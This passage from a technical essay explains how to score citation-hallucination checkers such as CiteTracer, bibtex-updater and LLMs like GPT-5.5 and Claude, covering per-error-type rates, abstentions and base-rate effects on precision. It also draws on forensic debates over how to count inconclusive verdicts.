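| Hallucinator | 90.1% | 90.1% |

In the published results Hallucinator appears more precise than GPT-5.5, and on equal terms the order is reversed.

Hallucinator was not tested on 271 of the references. Its precision would stay at 90.1% if it flagged none of them as hallucinated and drop to 48.4% if it flagged them all. The true figure is probably in between, because Hallucinator decides mainly by title and author, and the P3 entries have the right title and authors, so most would pass. Even if it flagged all 91 name variants, its precision would be about 70%. These are guesses, but Li and colleagues could have measured the precision by running the tool on the missing references.

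The PDF results have a similar gap. Hallucinator's figures cover only 1,379 of the 2,147 references labelled REAL or HALLUCINATED in the PDF files. Its parser may have lost the others. Hallucinator caught 212 hallucinated references, 26.5% of the 800 that were scored but only 18.7% of the 1,132 in the files. An editor who relies on the tool would get the lower detection rate.

### What to print

A report on a checker with three verdicts should start with the table of counts. The table needs a row for every label in the test data, even for tools that lack the matching verdict, and a separate column for references that received no verdict because parsing failed or a service returned an error. For a checker with only two verdicts, the POTENTIAL column is empty, and the POTENTIAL row shows which verdict the checker defaults to.

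Precision, recall and F1 for each verdict come next, followed by any average and its formula. Baygin and colleagues ask for much the same in their checklist: the number of cases in each class, the averaging rule, the values for each class, and either the full table or a file of predictions that lets readers recompute everything. Small classes also need a margin of error. With 271 references, GPT-5.5's recall of 28.8% has a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 34%.

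The counts come first because the measures can be calculated from them, but the counts can't be recovered from the measures. Li and colleagues list the true and false positives and negatives of each class for Claude Opus 4.7, which missed 190 of the 271 POTENTIAL references. Based on those lists alone, it could have called anywhere from 5 to 100 of the 190 real and the rest hallucinated. If it called 5 real, it fails as GPT-5.5 does, and if it called 100 real, its mistakes are almost evenly split between the two wrong verdicts. One more cell of the three-by-three table would be enough to determine the exact split.

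The mistakes also differ in how much harm they do, which is why *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) recommends showing the full table when there are more than two classes. With the counts, readers can weigh the mistakes for themselves. If we set aside the POTENTIAL references and the burden of reviews, GPT-5.5 made 60 false accusations and missed 36 hallucinated references, while Gemini made 26 false accusations and missed 448. Gemini's macro F1 is much lower, but it would be the better choice for anyone who considers a false accusation more than about 12 times as bad as a miss.

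## True and false positive rates for each kind of error

GPT-5.5's recall on POTENTIAL references was 28.8%. It recognised 78.0% of the name variants, such as "Kate" for "Katherine", but only 3.9% of the invented details that no source records. An editor could rely on it for nicknames but not for page numbers, and the difference isn't visible in the combined figure. The HALLUCINATED class also mixes different kinds of error, such as invented titles and wrong years.

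### Two rates for each type

For any type of error, the two rates are:

- True positive rate = references of that type that the checker labels as that type / all references of that type
- False positive rate = other references that the checker labels as that type / all other references

The "other references", often called the rest, include sound references as well as references with different errors. In the benchmark that Li and colleagues built for CiteTracer, the rest for wrong years consists of 2,255 references: 1,023 real, 271 POTENTIAL and 961 with another hallucinated detail. Some of their results on BibTeX input were:

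| Type of error | References | GPT-5.5, true positive rate | GPT-5.5, false positive rate | Gemini 3.1 Pro, true positive rate | CiteTracer, true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name variant (P1) | 91 | 78.0% | 0.1% | 19.8% | 100.0% |
| Unindexed detail (P3) | 180 | 3.9% | 0.2% | 7.2% | 99.4% |
| Wrong title (H1) | 200 | 90.5% | 1.2% | 19.5% | 100.0% |
| Wrong authors (H2) | 198 | 88.9% | 2.4% | 25.8% | 99.0% |
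| Wrong venue (H3) | 197 | 92.4% | 0.2% | 53.3% | 99.5% |
| Wrong year (H4) | 195 | 98.5% | 0.3% | 69.7% | 95.4% |
| Wrong identifier (H5) | 200 | 98.5% | 0.0% | 47.0% | 100.0% |
| Contradicted minor detail (H6) | 166 | 94.0% | 7.6% | 19.3% | 100.0% |

Gemini's recall on HALLUCINATED references was 46.3% overall, but it ranged from 19% to 70% depending on the kind of error. Gemini identified most wrong years but fewer than a fifth of wrong titles, although a wrong title is usually the stronger sign that a work doesn't exist.

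These rates count a detection only if the checker names the right error. CiteTracer's lowest rate is 95.4%, for wrong years. It flagged all 195 references with a wrong year, but called nine of them hallucinated for some other reason. An editor who only wanted to know which references to distrust would therefore have missed none of them.

Developers can also use the rates for each kind of error to decide what to fix. When GPT-5.5 read the references from PDF files, its rate fell from 78.0% to 40.2% for name variants and from 90.5% to 72.2% for wrong titles, but rose slightly for contradicted minor details. Extracting names and titles more accurately would probably help it most.

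### What the "rest" contains

A low false positive rate can still produce many false alarms, because so many cases don't contain the error. GPT-5.5's false positive rate of 7.6% for contradicted minor details amounts to about 174 wrong labels, compared with 156 correct ones, so more than half of its labels for this error were wrong.

GPT-5.5 labelled 174 POTENTIAL references as hallucinated. It missed only 20 name variants, so at least 154 of the 174 probably had an unindexed detail, which it tends to treat as wrong.

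GPTZero's result for wrong years is more extreme. On PDF files it caught 72.8% of them, its best rate for any type of error, but its false positive rate was 33.6%. That rate applies to about 1,930 other references, because Li and colleagues left the POTENTIAL ones out of GPTZero's test. The tool therefore gave about 140 correct warnings of a wrong year and about 650 false ones, so fewer than one in five were right. Preprints may explain many of the false warnings, since a paper often appears online a year before it is published at a conference.

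At least 270 of the false year warnings must have fallen on references with a different error, since GPTZero flagged only 372 sound references for any reason. An editor who followed up one of those 270 would find a real problem, though not the one in the warning. A single false positive rate counts these warnings the same as warnings on sound references, so separate rates for sound references and for references with other errors would be more useful.

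### CiteTracer and the unindexed details

CiteTracer recognised 179 of the 180 unindexed details (99.4%), while GPT-5.5 recognised seven. Li and colleagues describe these as details that "no connector indexes", using the same word they use for CiteTracer's links to its academic sources. They don't list the sources used to assign the labels, but these were probably mostly the ones CiteTracer searches. If so, the 99.4% mainly measures whether the program follows its own rule when those sources lack a detail.

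### The 14 types in HALLMARK

Kim and colleagues measure detection more loosely in HALLMARK, where a checker gets credit for flagging a hallucinated reference even if it names the wrong error. A sound reference has no error type, so each checker has one false positive rate for all types.

On this measure, GPT-5.1 and bibtex-updater look almost equally good overall, with detection rates of 83.7% and 82.0% in the main test. Their results by type are very different:

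| Type | What is wrong | GPT-5.1 | bibtex-updater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented DOI | The DOI leads nowhere | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Nonexistent venue | Nobody has heard of the conference or journal | 100.0% | 43.6% |
| Placeholder authors | Names such as "John Doe" | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Future date | The year has not arrived yet | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Invented title | The authors are real, the title is not | 89.4% | 100.0% |
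| Wrong venue | A real paper at the wrong conference | 85.1% | 44.7% |
| Swapped authors | A real paper with another paper's authors | 44.8% | 98.5% |
| Preprint as published | A preprint cited as a conference paper | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| Real DOI, invented details | The DOI belongs to a different work | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Near-miss title | A real title with one or two words changed | 57.7% | 88.5% |
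| Invented work | The whole reference is made up | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| Merged citation | Details from two or three papers | – | – |
| Shortened author list | Middle authors missing without "et al." | – | – |
| Preprint mismatch | A preprint with the wrong venue and year | – | – |

The last three are stress tests that Kim and colleagues could not trace to any documented case and left out of their table of rates.

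Swapped authors and near-miss titles are the hardest types of error for almost every language model to catch. The median model caught about half of the swapped authors and two-thirds of the near-miss titles, compared with at least 81% of every other main type. Detecting either error requires exact knowledge of the particular paper, because every part of the reference looks plausible.

Some models may have no ability to recognise swapped authors at all. A model that flags 41% of sound references would catch about 41% of them by luck, so the detection rate has to be compared with the false positive rate:

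| Model | Swapped authors flagged | Sound references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.0% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.6% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.2% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6% | 5.0% |

The Claude results are from September 2026 and the others from May. Only the two Claude models clearly distinguish swapped authors from correct ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 catches many errors, but it also flags many correct references.

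Part of the difficulty with near-miss titles comes from the labels. Kim and colleagues made these entries by swapping synonyms, but also by changing British to American spelling, removing an article or dropping a hyphen, so that "self-supervised" became "self supervised". CiteTracer's rules would treat the missing hyphen as a difference in form. A model that accepts such a reference is arguably right, but HALLMARK counts it as a miss.

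The rates by type also explain why an experiment by Kim and colleagues had disappointing results. They ran bibtex-updater on every reference and gave GPT-5.1 its findings as evidence. The model improved overall, and its false positive rate fell from 41.1% to 14.4%. But it detected only 47.8% of swapped authors, though the tool had flagged 98.5% of them, and its detection rate for near-miss titles fell to 50.0%. Kim and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.1 discounted the mismatches as possible database errors.

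The two hard types are fairly rare in practice. Of 72 hallucinated citations from published audits, 40 were entirely invented, five had near-miss titles and three had swapped authors. Audits may overlook subtle errors, but entire inventions were also the most common type among ChatGPT citations that Walters and Wilder checked by hand. Kim and colleagues used part of that set, in which 139 of 169 hallucinated citations were entirely invented. But subtle errors may become more common as models improve. Sonnet 4.6 caught 94% of the hallucinated citations from GPT-3.5 but only 58% of those from GPT-4, which invented fewer works and made subtler mistakes.

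Real hallucinations also tend to contain several errors, which gives a checker more chances to catch them. At least two fields were wrong in 79% of HALLMARK's real-world cases, compared with 13% of the entries that Kim and colleagues made by altering real references. bibtex-updater caught 74.7% of references with one wrong field and all of those with several, so its detection rate on altered entries probably understates how often it would catch a typical fabrication.

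### When a detection becomes a false accusation

All these rates depend on which references count as hallucinated. ICML, a large machine learning conference, gave its area chairs a fairly narrow definition in 2026. Under this definition, a reference is hallucinated if they can't find any document with a similar title, there is no evidence that the venue exists, or the author list includes people who didn't write the paper.

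A real but incorrect venue is not enough, and neither are minor differences in the title or a few missing or misspelled authors. ICML also excuses an author list swapped with another paper's, because this is a common error in BibTeX files. For HALLMARK's types, the guidance implies these answers:

| Hallucinated? | Types |
|---|---|
| Yes | Invented work, invented title, real DOI with invented details, nonexistent venue, placeholder authors |
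| No | Wrong venue, preprint as published, swapped authors, near-miss title |
| Unclear | Invented DOI, future date, merged citation, shortened author list, preprint mismatch |

The four types in the "no" row make up about a third of the hallucinated references in HALLMARK's main test.

Shi and colleagues and Li and colleagues both use broader definitions, under which a wrong venue can be enough for a reference to count as hallucinated. Li and colleagues' "wrong authors" type also combines added and missing authors, which ICML's guidance treats differently, so GPT-5.5's 88.9% for this type can't be converted into a rate under ICML's definition.

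The conferences' definitions may differ less than the benchmarks' do. Kim and colleagues contrast ICML's rules with ICLR's description, which included references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". But ICML presents its list as ICLR's own guidance, so the two probably applied similar rules. At ACL, experts confirmed that the flagged references did not exist, which also suggests a narrow definition.

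To measure how much the definition matters, Kim and colleagues rescored 20 checker configurations on a second test set. They focused on wrong venues, preprints cited as published, shortened author lists and preprint mismatches, because the cited work exists in all four cases. These types account for 139 of the set's 519 hallucinated references. Kim and colleagues first counted flags on these references as correct, then excluded the references, and finally counted the flags as false accusations.

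Their measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four cells of a two-by-two table:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are true and false positives, and TN and FN are true and false negatives. A perfect checker scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. Five of the configurations scored as follows:

| Checker | Share of the 139 flagged | MCC, flags correct | MCC, left out | MCC, flags are false accusations |
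|---|---|---|---|---|
| bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 0.941 | 0.936 | 0.668 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 0.743 | 0.767 | 0.569 |
| bibtex-updater | 60% | 0.738 | 0.845 | 0.688 |
| Opus 4.7 | 79% | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.573 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 0.427 | 0.517 | 0.459 |

The two-stage combination performs best under the first two readings, but bibtex-updater alone does better than it under the third. The published rates imply that when the definition changes, the combination's false positive rate rises from 6% to about 35%, and bibtex-updater's from 8% to about 24%.

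The choice between the two also depends on how one weighs the mistakes. Under the third reading, the combination makes about 156 false accusations and misses about four hallucinated references, while bibtex-updater makes about 108 and misses about 28. The combination is still better for anyone who considers a miss more than twice as bad as a false accusation.

Some of the detections on the 139 references may also be partly due to how the entries were made. A simple program that used only surface features, such as which fields were present and how long they were, caught 39% of them with a false positive rate of 9.6%.

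The third reading is close to ICML's definition but not identical to it. Kim and colleagues describe the other ten types as works that don't exist, yet a reference with swapped authors has the title and venue of a real paper. Under ICML's rules, Opus 4.7's 94.0% on swapped authors would be a false positive rate, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 10.6% would be the better result. Rescoring the whole benchmark by those rules could change the ranking again.

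Some users need a narrow definition and others a broad one. A conference that rejects papers over hallucinated references has good reason to excuse errors that authors often make by accident, whereas a copy editor wants to find every wrong detail. A checker can serve both by reporting the type of error with each verdict, so that users can decide which types to act on.

### Small cells

Each of the 11 main types in HALLMARK's main test has only 26 to 76 references. Kim and colleagues calculate that with 30 references of a type, two checkers may have to differ by about 36 percentage points for a test to detect the difference reliably. The gap between GPT-5.1 and bibtex-updater on swapped authors is large enough to take seriously, but most smaller gaps are not.

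The set of ChatGPT citations contains only 12 references with wrong authors. Sonnet 4.6's detection rate on them was 18.2%, which fits two detections in 11 references and one abstention. A common way to calculate the margin of error is the Wilson interval. For a detection rate p among n references, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Two detections in 11 give a range from roughly 5% to 48%. GPT-5.1 and bibtex-updater each caught three of the 12, or 25%, with a range from 9% to 53%. These results can't rank the three checkers, and "2 of 11" would tell readers more than "18.2%" does.

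A small cell can still reveal a very large difference. bibtex-updater caught 98.5% of swapped authors in the main test, far above the upper limit of 53% for the ChatGPT citations. In the nine cases it missed, it found the real paper but abstained instead of flagging the authors. The whole author list is wrong in the main test, whereas ChatGPT may have got only some of the authors wrong. Two test sets can use the same name for errors that differ greatly in difficulty.

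## How to score a checker that declines to decide

Of the twelve ChatGPT citations with wrong author lists, bibtex-updater correctly flagged three and abstained on nine. Its detection rate is 25% if abstentions count as misses and 100% if they are left out.

Both calculations are correct. Each reference in HALLMARK is either real or hallucinated, but the program can give three verdicts, so its results fill a table with two rows and three columns. Detection rates and false positive rates are defined for only two columns, so anyone who reports them has to decide how to count the uncertain verdicts.

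### Three scorings of the same verdicts

For bibtex-updater's verdicts in the main test, Kim and colleagues give rates rather than counts, but only one set of counts fits the rates:

| | Verdict "hallucinated" | UNCERTAIN | Verdict "real" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In truth hallucinated** | 497 | 105 | 4 | 606 |
| **In truth real** | 26 | 49 | 438 | 513 |
| **Total** | 523 | 154 | 442 | 1,119 |

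The 154 abstentions are fewer than the 237 references that the program passed to a language model in the two-stage test, probably because a "not found" result counts as a flag here. Kim and colleagues score them in three ways:

| Abstentions | Detection rate | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 497 / 501 = 0.992 | 26 / 464 = 0.056 | 0.971 |
| Counted as real | 497 / 606 = 0.820 | 26 / 513 = 0.051 | 0.880 |
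| Counted as flags | 0.987 | 0.140 | 0.937 |

The last row has no fractions because the published rates don't quite match the counts. Counting all 154 abstentions as flags would give 602 / 606 = 0.993 and 75 / 513 = 0.146, so seven of them apparently still count as real. The discrepancy is small and does not occur in the benchmark's second public test set.

Which row to use depends on what happens to an uncertain reference. If nobody checks it, it is published like a real one, and the middle row gives the rates that apply to the journal's readers. If the journal sends every uncertain reference back and demands proof, the verdict affects authors the same way a flag does. If a person settles each case, the first row describes the program's own verdicts, and the workload from abstentions should be reported separately.

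The rows don't show how the program would do if it had to guess. If it guessed correctly on all 154, its detection rate would be 0.993 and its false positive rate would be 0.051. If every guess were wrong, the rates would be 0.820 and 0.146.

Kim and colleagues conclude that conservative matching, not abstention, keeps the program's false positive rate low, because the rate hardly differs between the first two rows. The comparison can't show this, because both rates count the same 26 wrongly flagged references. Leaving out the abstentions only reduces the denominator from 513 to 464. Testing whether abstaining keeps the rate low would require making the program decide on the 49 real references it declined to judge.

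Comparisons between tools are also misleading when the tools' abstentions are scored by different rules. HALLMARK's main results leave out language models' abstentions but count bibtex-updater's as "real". GPT-5.1 almost never abstained, so its detection rate of 83.7% is about the same under either rule. bibtex-updater's detection rate is 82.0%, but it would be 99.2% if its abstentions were left out too. In the test that service errors disrupted, DeepSeek-R1's detection rate is 80.9% if unanswered references are left out and 64.4% if they count as real.

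### Coverage and the risk-coverage curve

Coverage is the share of references on which a checker commits to "real" or "hallucinated", here 965 / 1,119, or 0.86. Without this figure, a checker that judges almost nothing could appear perfect. For example, a checker might flag one reference whose listed author is "John Doe", pass one paper that it finds in every database, and answer UNCERTAIN to the other 1,117. If abstentions are excluded, its detection rate is 1 / 1 and its false positive rate is 0 / 1, but its coverage is 2 / 1,119, or 0.002.

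To close this loophole, Kim and colleagues report coverage together with the rates calculated by counting abstentions as flags. The imaginary program would then have a false positive rate of 512 / 513, or 99.8%. If its abstentions were instead counted as "real" verdicts, it would have caught only one of 606 hallucinated references.

Reporting coverage for each row of the table is better still. bibtex-updater judged 90% of the real references but only 83% of the hallucinated ones, so it was more likely to decline the references a user most wants it to catch.

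If a checker attaches a confidence to each verdict, its users can choose the coverage by ignoring the least confident verdicts. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the remaining verdicts at each level of coverage. Suppose we sort ten verdicts from most to least confident, and the sixth, ninth and tenth are wrong. The error rate is 3/10 at full coverage, 1/8 at 80% and zero at 50%. If errors were equally common at every level of confidence, the curve would be roughly flat, and ignoring the least confident verdicts would not lower the error rate.

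In Kim and colleagues' version, the risk is the false positive rate, and the least confident verdicts are those whose probability of hallucination is closest to 0.5. Withholding about a tenth of the verdicts had these effects on five language models (the Claude results are from September 2026 and the others from May):

| Model | False positive rate, all verdicts | At 90% coverage | F1, all verdicts | At 90% coverage |
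|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.4% | 9.8% | 89.0% | 90.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.1% | 11.9% | 89.3% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 22.2% | 78.3% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 9.7% | 63.1% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.2% | 69.9% | 72.7% | 71.1% |

Withholding Opus 4.7's least confident verdicts cut its false positive rate by more than a third, so those verdicts included many of its false accusations. DeepSeek-V3.2's confidence was about as high in its false accusations as in its other verdicts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, withholding verdicts lowered F1 by five points and barely changed the false positive rate, so many of the withheld verdicts were correct flags.

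### Cartridge cases and 323 inconclusive answers

Forensic scientists have argued about the middle column for years, because courts ask them for an error rate. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, sent eight comparisons each to 228 firearms examiners in US crime laboratories. Each comparison consisted of three cartridge cases from one pistol and a fourth from either the same pistol or another. An examiner could answer "identification" (same gun), "elimination" (different guns) or "inconclusive". The 1,811 answers were:

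| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same gun** | 851 | 59 | 1 | 911 |
| **Different guns** | 5 | 323 | 572 | 900 |

The examiners made six outright mistakes. The five false identifications are the ones that could help convict an innocent person, but the error rate for different guns could be anything from 0.6% to 36%. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, list four formulas, which give these results for the cartridge cases:

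| Inconclusive answers | Error rate, different guns | Error rate, same gun |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 5 / 577 = 0.9% | 1 / 852 = 0.1% |
| In the total, but not errors | 5 / 900 = 0.6% | 1 / 911 = 0.1% |
| Half an error each | 166.5 / 900 = 18.5% | 30.5 / 911 = 3.3% |
| Errors | 328 / 900 = 36.4% | 60 / 911 = 6.6% |

The low error rates are also a poor guide to how often examiners reach the right answer. The share of different guns they correctly eliminated falls from 99% to 64% when inconclusive answers are included.

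In one handwriting test, changing which answers and examiners were counted nearly tripled a disputed error rate. The test involved 86 examiners, who made 3,713 decisions about samples by different writers. The published false positive rate was 3.1%, based on 114 decisions that wrongly gave a definite "same writer" answer. Kukucka (2022) recalculated the rate in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*. Leaving out inconclusive answers raises it to 3.6%. Adding 147 wrong answers of "probably the same writer" raises it to 8.2%, and restricting the count to examiners who finished every comparison gives 9.1%.

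The team that ran the test answered in *Reply to Kukucka* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022). They corrected the 8.2% to 9.3%, which is worse for the examiners, but denied that anyone could skip the difficult comparisons. They also rejected the idea of a single error rate. In their figures an inconclusive answer counts as neither a false positive nor a true negative, so an examiner who often declines to decide will have a low rate of correct answers. This is fair as long as readers see both the false positive rate and the rate of correct answers.

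### Is an inconclusive answer an error?

Dror and Scurich, who proposed the panel of experts discussed earlier, would count an inconclusive answer as an error if the evidence was good enough for a conclusion. Otherwise, examiners could keep their error rates low by declining every hard comparison. An inconclusive answer can also hurt an innocent suspect, because it probably won't clear them and an elimination could.

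Arkes and Koehler argued in 2021 that a firearms examiner's inconclusive answer is neither right nor wrong. The examiner is saying that there is too little evidence to decide, and makes no claim about the guns that could be true or false. On this view, the answer should not be scored as correct or as an error.

Guyll and colleagues agree with Arkes and Koehler, and add a practical objection to panels. Two panels may disagree about which pairs contain enough information, and one panel may change its mind, so the same answer could be right one time and wrong the next. An algorithm could judge more consistently, but somebody would still have to choose its measure of similarity and its cut-off.

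Nine scientists at NIST, the US standards institute, accept that an inconclusive answer is neither right nor wrong, and conclude that error rates alone are the wrong summary. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, describe a method that answers "inconclusive" to every comparison. It never decides, so it never errs, and its false positive and false negative rates are both 0%. A method that answers every comparison correctly has the same two rates. They recommend publishing the whole two-by-three table, and give another pair of invented methods to show why:

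| | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Method 3, same source** | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| **Method 3, different sources** | 1% | 40% | 59% |
| **Method 4, same source** | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| **Method 4, different sources** | 1% | 10% | 89% |

Methods 3 and 4 both have error rates of 1% in each direction. But Method 3 gives an inconclusive answer four times as often when the sources differ as when they are the same, and Method 4 does the reverse. The error rates don't show that a jury that hears "inconclusive" should lean towards different sources with Method 3 and towards the same source with Method 4.

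Swofford and colleagues propose a separate check of whether the examiner followed the method, because publishing the table doesn't by itself deal with examiners who decline to answer out of laziness or excessive caution. If a pair met the method's criteria for an identification and the examiner answered "inconclusive", the answer was inappropriate, though still neither correct nor incorrect. An identification that did not meet the criteria is also inappropriate, even if the two items come from the same source. This check provides the scrutiny Dror and Scurich want without changing the error rate.

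Tests of citation checkers could separate the two kinds of score in the same way. CiteTracer's benchmark combines them in one table, so a checker that flags an invented but unindexed page range loses a point for breaking the rule, even though it is right about the reference. HALLMARK's labels, by contrast, can't show whether an abstention was justified.

### An inconclusive answer as evidence

The six counts also show how much an inconclusive answer is worth as evidence. Guyll and colleagues calculate its likelihood ratio, which divides the share of same-gun comparisons that received the answer by the share of different-gun comparisons that did:

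LR = (59 / 911) / (323 / 900) ≈ 0.18

A ratio of 1 would mean that an inconclusive answer is no evidence either way. A ratio of 0.18 multiplies the odds of different guns by about 5.6, which would raise a starting probability of 50% to about 85%. The factor was 3.2 for one model of pistol and 55.8 for the other. The larger figure depends on only three inconclusive answers about same-gun pairs, and its 95% interval starts at 17.

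Part of this effect comes from the about 18% of examiners who never gave an elimination. They answered "inconclusive" to every different-gun comparison and "identification" to every same-gun one, so their "inconclusive" effectively meant "different guns". This may be because some laboratories forbid eliminations that rest only on fine marks. These examiners must have given roughly 160 of the 323 inconclusive answers. Without them, the factor of 5.6 would drop to a little under 3.

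Guyll and colleagues worry that jurors will take "inconclusive" to mean that the examination revealed nothing, and they want prosecutors to disclose such results to the defence. But an inconclusive answer doesn't favour the suspect in every field. Luby and Kadane analysed a fingerprint test and a bullet test, treating items that examiners called unsuitable as inconclusive. Inconclusive answers were 2.2 times as common for same-source pairs as for different-source pairs in the fingerprint test, but only a third as common in the bullet test.

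The same calculation works for bibtex-updater, with hallucinated references in the numerator:

LR = (105 / 606) / (49 / 513) ≈ 1.8

An abstention by this program therefore multiplies the odds of hallucination by about 1.8. A flag multiplies them by about 16, and a verdict of "real" divides them by about 130. Abstentions are probably even weaker evidence of hallucination in ordinary reference lists, where the program would also abstain on some real works that are missing from every database.

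### The examiner or the evidence

An inconclusive answer may be due to poor evidence or to a cautious examiner. *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions* (Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas, 2020) reviews several firearms tests and reports that the rate of inconclusive answers differs sharply between regions with different norms for training and reporting. This suggests that inconclusive answers depend largely on habit.

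Luby and Kadane try to measure how large. Imagine that eight examiners each judge the same four items, and that a quarter of all the answers are inconclusive. If two examiners never reach a conclusion and the other six always do, the examiners are the cause. If all eight decline to decide on the same item and on no other, the item is the cause. Real results fall between these extremes, so Luby and Kadane work out how much the rate of inconclusive answers varies from examiner to examiner and from item to item:

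r = variance between examiners / (variance between examiners + variance between items)

They then count that share of the inconclusive answers as failures:

failure rate = (errors + r × inconclusive answers) / all answers

Examiners in the two tests saw different sets of items, and an examiner with an unlucky set could look too cautious. To correct for this, Luby and Kadane use a model from school testing. Each examiner i has a tendency θᵢ to reach conclusions, each item j has a tendency ζⱼ to allow them, and the probability of a conclusion is

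1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ + ζⱼ))).

The variances of θ and ζ then replace the raw variances in r. For the fingerprints, and for the bullet examiners who made at least one elimination based on fine marks, the results were:

| Test | Errors only | All inconclusive answers as errors | Share due to examiners (r) | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, different sources | 0.1% | 20.8% | 20.0% | 4.2% |
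| Fingerprints, same source | 7.5% | 54.8% | 6.7% | 10.6% |
| Bullets, different sources | 0.8% | 58.3% | 86.9% | 50.7% |
| Bullets, same source | 3.6% | 25.5% | 36.7% | 11.6% |

Fingerprint examiners mostly declined to decide on the same pairs of prints. Firearms examiners disagreed much more about which pairs of bullets were too difficult to judge, especially when the bullets came from different guns. A court could reasonably ask why one examiner reached a conclusion about a pair and another did not.

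The method fails when examiners all behave alike. Some of the bullet examiners never made an elimination based on fine marks and were inconclusive on almost every different-source pair. With so little variation of either kind, r is close to zero divided by zero. It is 25% when calculated from the raw percentages and 99.5% when calculated from the model, giving the group a failure rate of 26% or 99.5%, respectively.

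The ratio r also depends on the choice of items, because a wider range of difficulty increases the share of inconclusive answers attributed to the items. Because r measures agreement rather than correctness, if all the examiners declined an easy comparison, none of those inconclusive answers would be attributed to the examiners. The ratio is most useful as an addition to the two-by-three table.

Nobody seems to have applied this method to citation checkers, although Kim and colleagues have released many of the verdicts for individual references. One of their results suggests that the choice of checker matters a great deal. Of the 237 references that bibtex-updater passed on, GPT-5.1 left none unresolved, GPT-5.4 left 22 and Sonnet 4.6 left 84.

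### Tests with only one row

Some tests of citation checkers fill only half of the two-by-three table. One is the test of CiteTracer by Li and colleagues on 957 confirmed fabrications:

| Source | HALLUCINATED | POTENTIAL | REAL | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 (807 references) | 796 | 11 | 0 | 98.6% |
| An unnamed conference (150 references) | 133 | 17 | 0 | 88.7% |
| Both (957 references) | 929 | 28 | 0 | 97.1% |

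Li and colleagues get 97.1% by counting the 28 POTENTIAL verdicts as misses. They also write that CiteTracer brought every confirmed fabrication to light, which counts those verdicts as detections and makes the rate 100%. Either reading is defensible. Their abstract's claim that CiteTracer detected 97.1% "without abstaining" is harder to defend, because by their own definition a person should inspect every POTENTIAL reference.

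The combined rate mostly reflects ICLR, which supplied 84% of the references. At the unnamed conference, CiteTracer put one in nine fabrications into the middle category because of ambiguous author names. An editor who acts only on HALLUCINATED verdicts would have missed those.

The set contains no valid references, so the test could not measure false positives. A program that labeled every reference hallucinated would have scored 100%. The best available estimates of the false-positive rate are still 3.3% (BibTeX) and 6.8% (PDF), from CiteTracer's synthetic benchmark.

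The fabrications may also have been easier to catch than average. CiteTracer found an average of 2.24 kinds of error in each one it flagged. ICLR screened its submissions with an automatic checker, so software had probably already caught most of its 807 fabrications, and any that the software missed would not be in the set.

In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a similar test of the AtomGPT reference checker, run in mid-2026 on 100 confirmed fabricated references from papers accepted at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The checker labelled 66 "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified". The detection rate is 66%, or 94% if "partial" counts as a detection. They emphasise the 94%, on the grounds that a "partial" verdict does not confirm the reference.

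The choice matters more than it may seem, because of how the checker computes its score. It compares the reference with the closest paper it can find, rates the agreement of each field from 0 to 100, and combines the ratings:

S = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

A score of 80 or more means "verified", 60 to 79 means "partial", and anything lower means "likely hallucinated". An identical title alone contributes 60 points, so if the search finds the real paper, the checker never labels a reference with a real title and entirely wrong authors "likely hallucinated". It can then detect this kind of error only if "partial" counts as a detection.

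But if "partial" counts as a detection on a fabricated reference, it must also count as a false alarm on a sound one. Neralla and colleagues tested no sound references, so they could not measure how often that happens. They acknowledge that a tool that flagged everything would have scored perfectly on their test, and they plan a balanced one.

The missing row for CiteTracer would not have been hard to fill. The 688 submissions that contained the confirmed fabrications must also cite many real works. Checking a sample of these real references by hand would show how often CiteTracer labels them HALLUCINATED and how often POTENTIAL.

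## Reviewing uncertain cases when hallucinations are rare

More than half the references in HALLMARK's main test are hallucinated. In an ordinary reference list nearly all are real, so even a checker with a low false positive rate can flag more real references than hallucinated ones. Uncertain verdicts can also fall mostly on real references, and a person is supposed to look for the cited work each time.

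### How precision depends on the base rate

Let π be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. A reference picked at random is hallucinated and flagged with probability πd, and real but flagged anyway with probability (1 − π)f. Precision is the first of these as a share of both:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

This is Bayes' rule. For bibtex-updater, with d = 0.820 and f = 0.051, a base rate of 2% gives 0.0164 / (0.0164 + 0.0500), or about 25%. Kim and colleagues report 24.8% from the unrounded rates, along with 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 (tested in September 2026) and 4.0% for GPT-5.1 (tested in May). At other base rates the same formula gives:

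| Checker | Precision at 0.5% | At 2% | At 5% | At 54%, as in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
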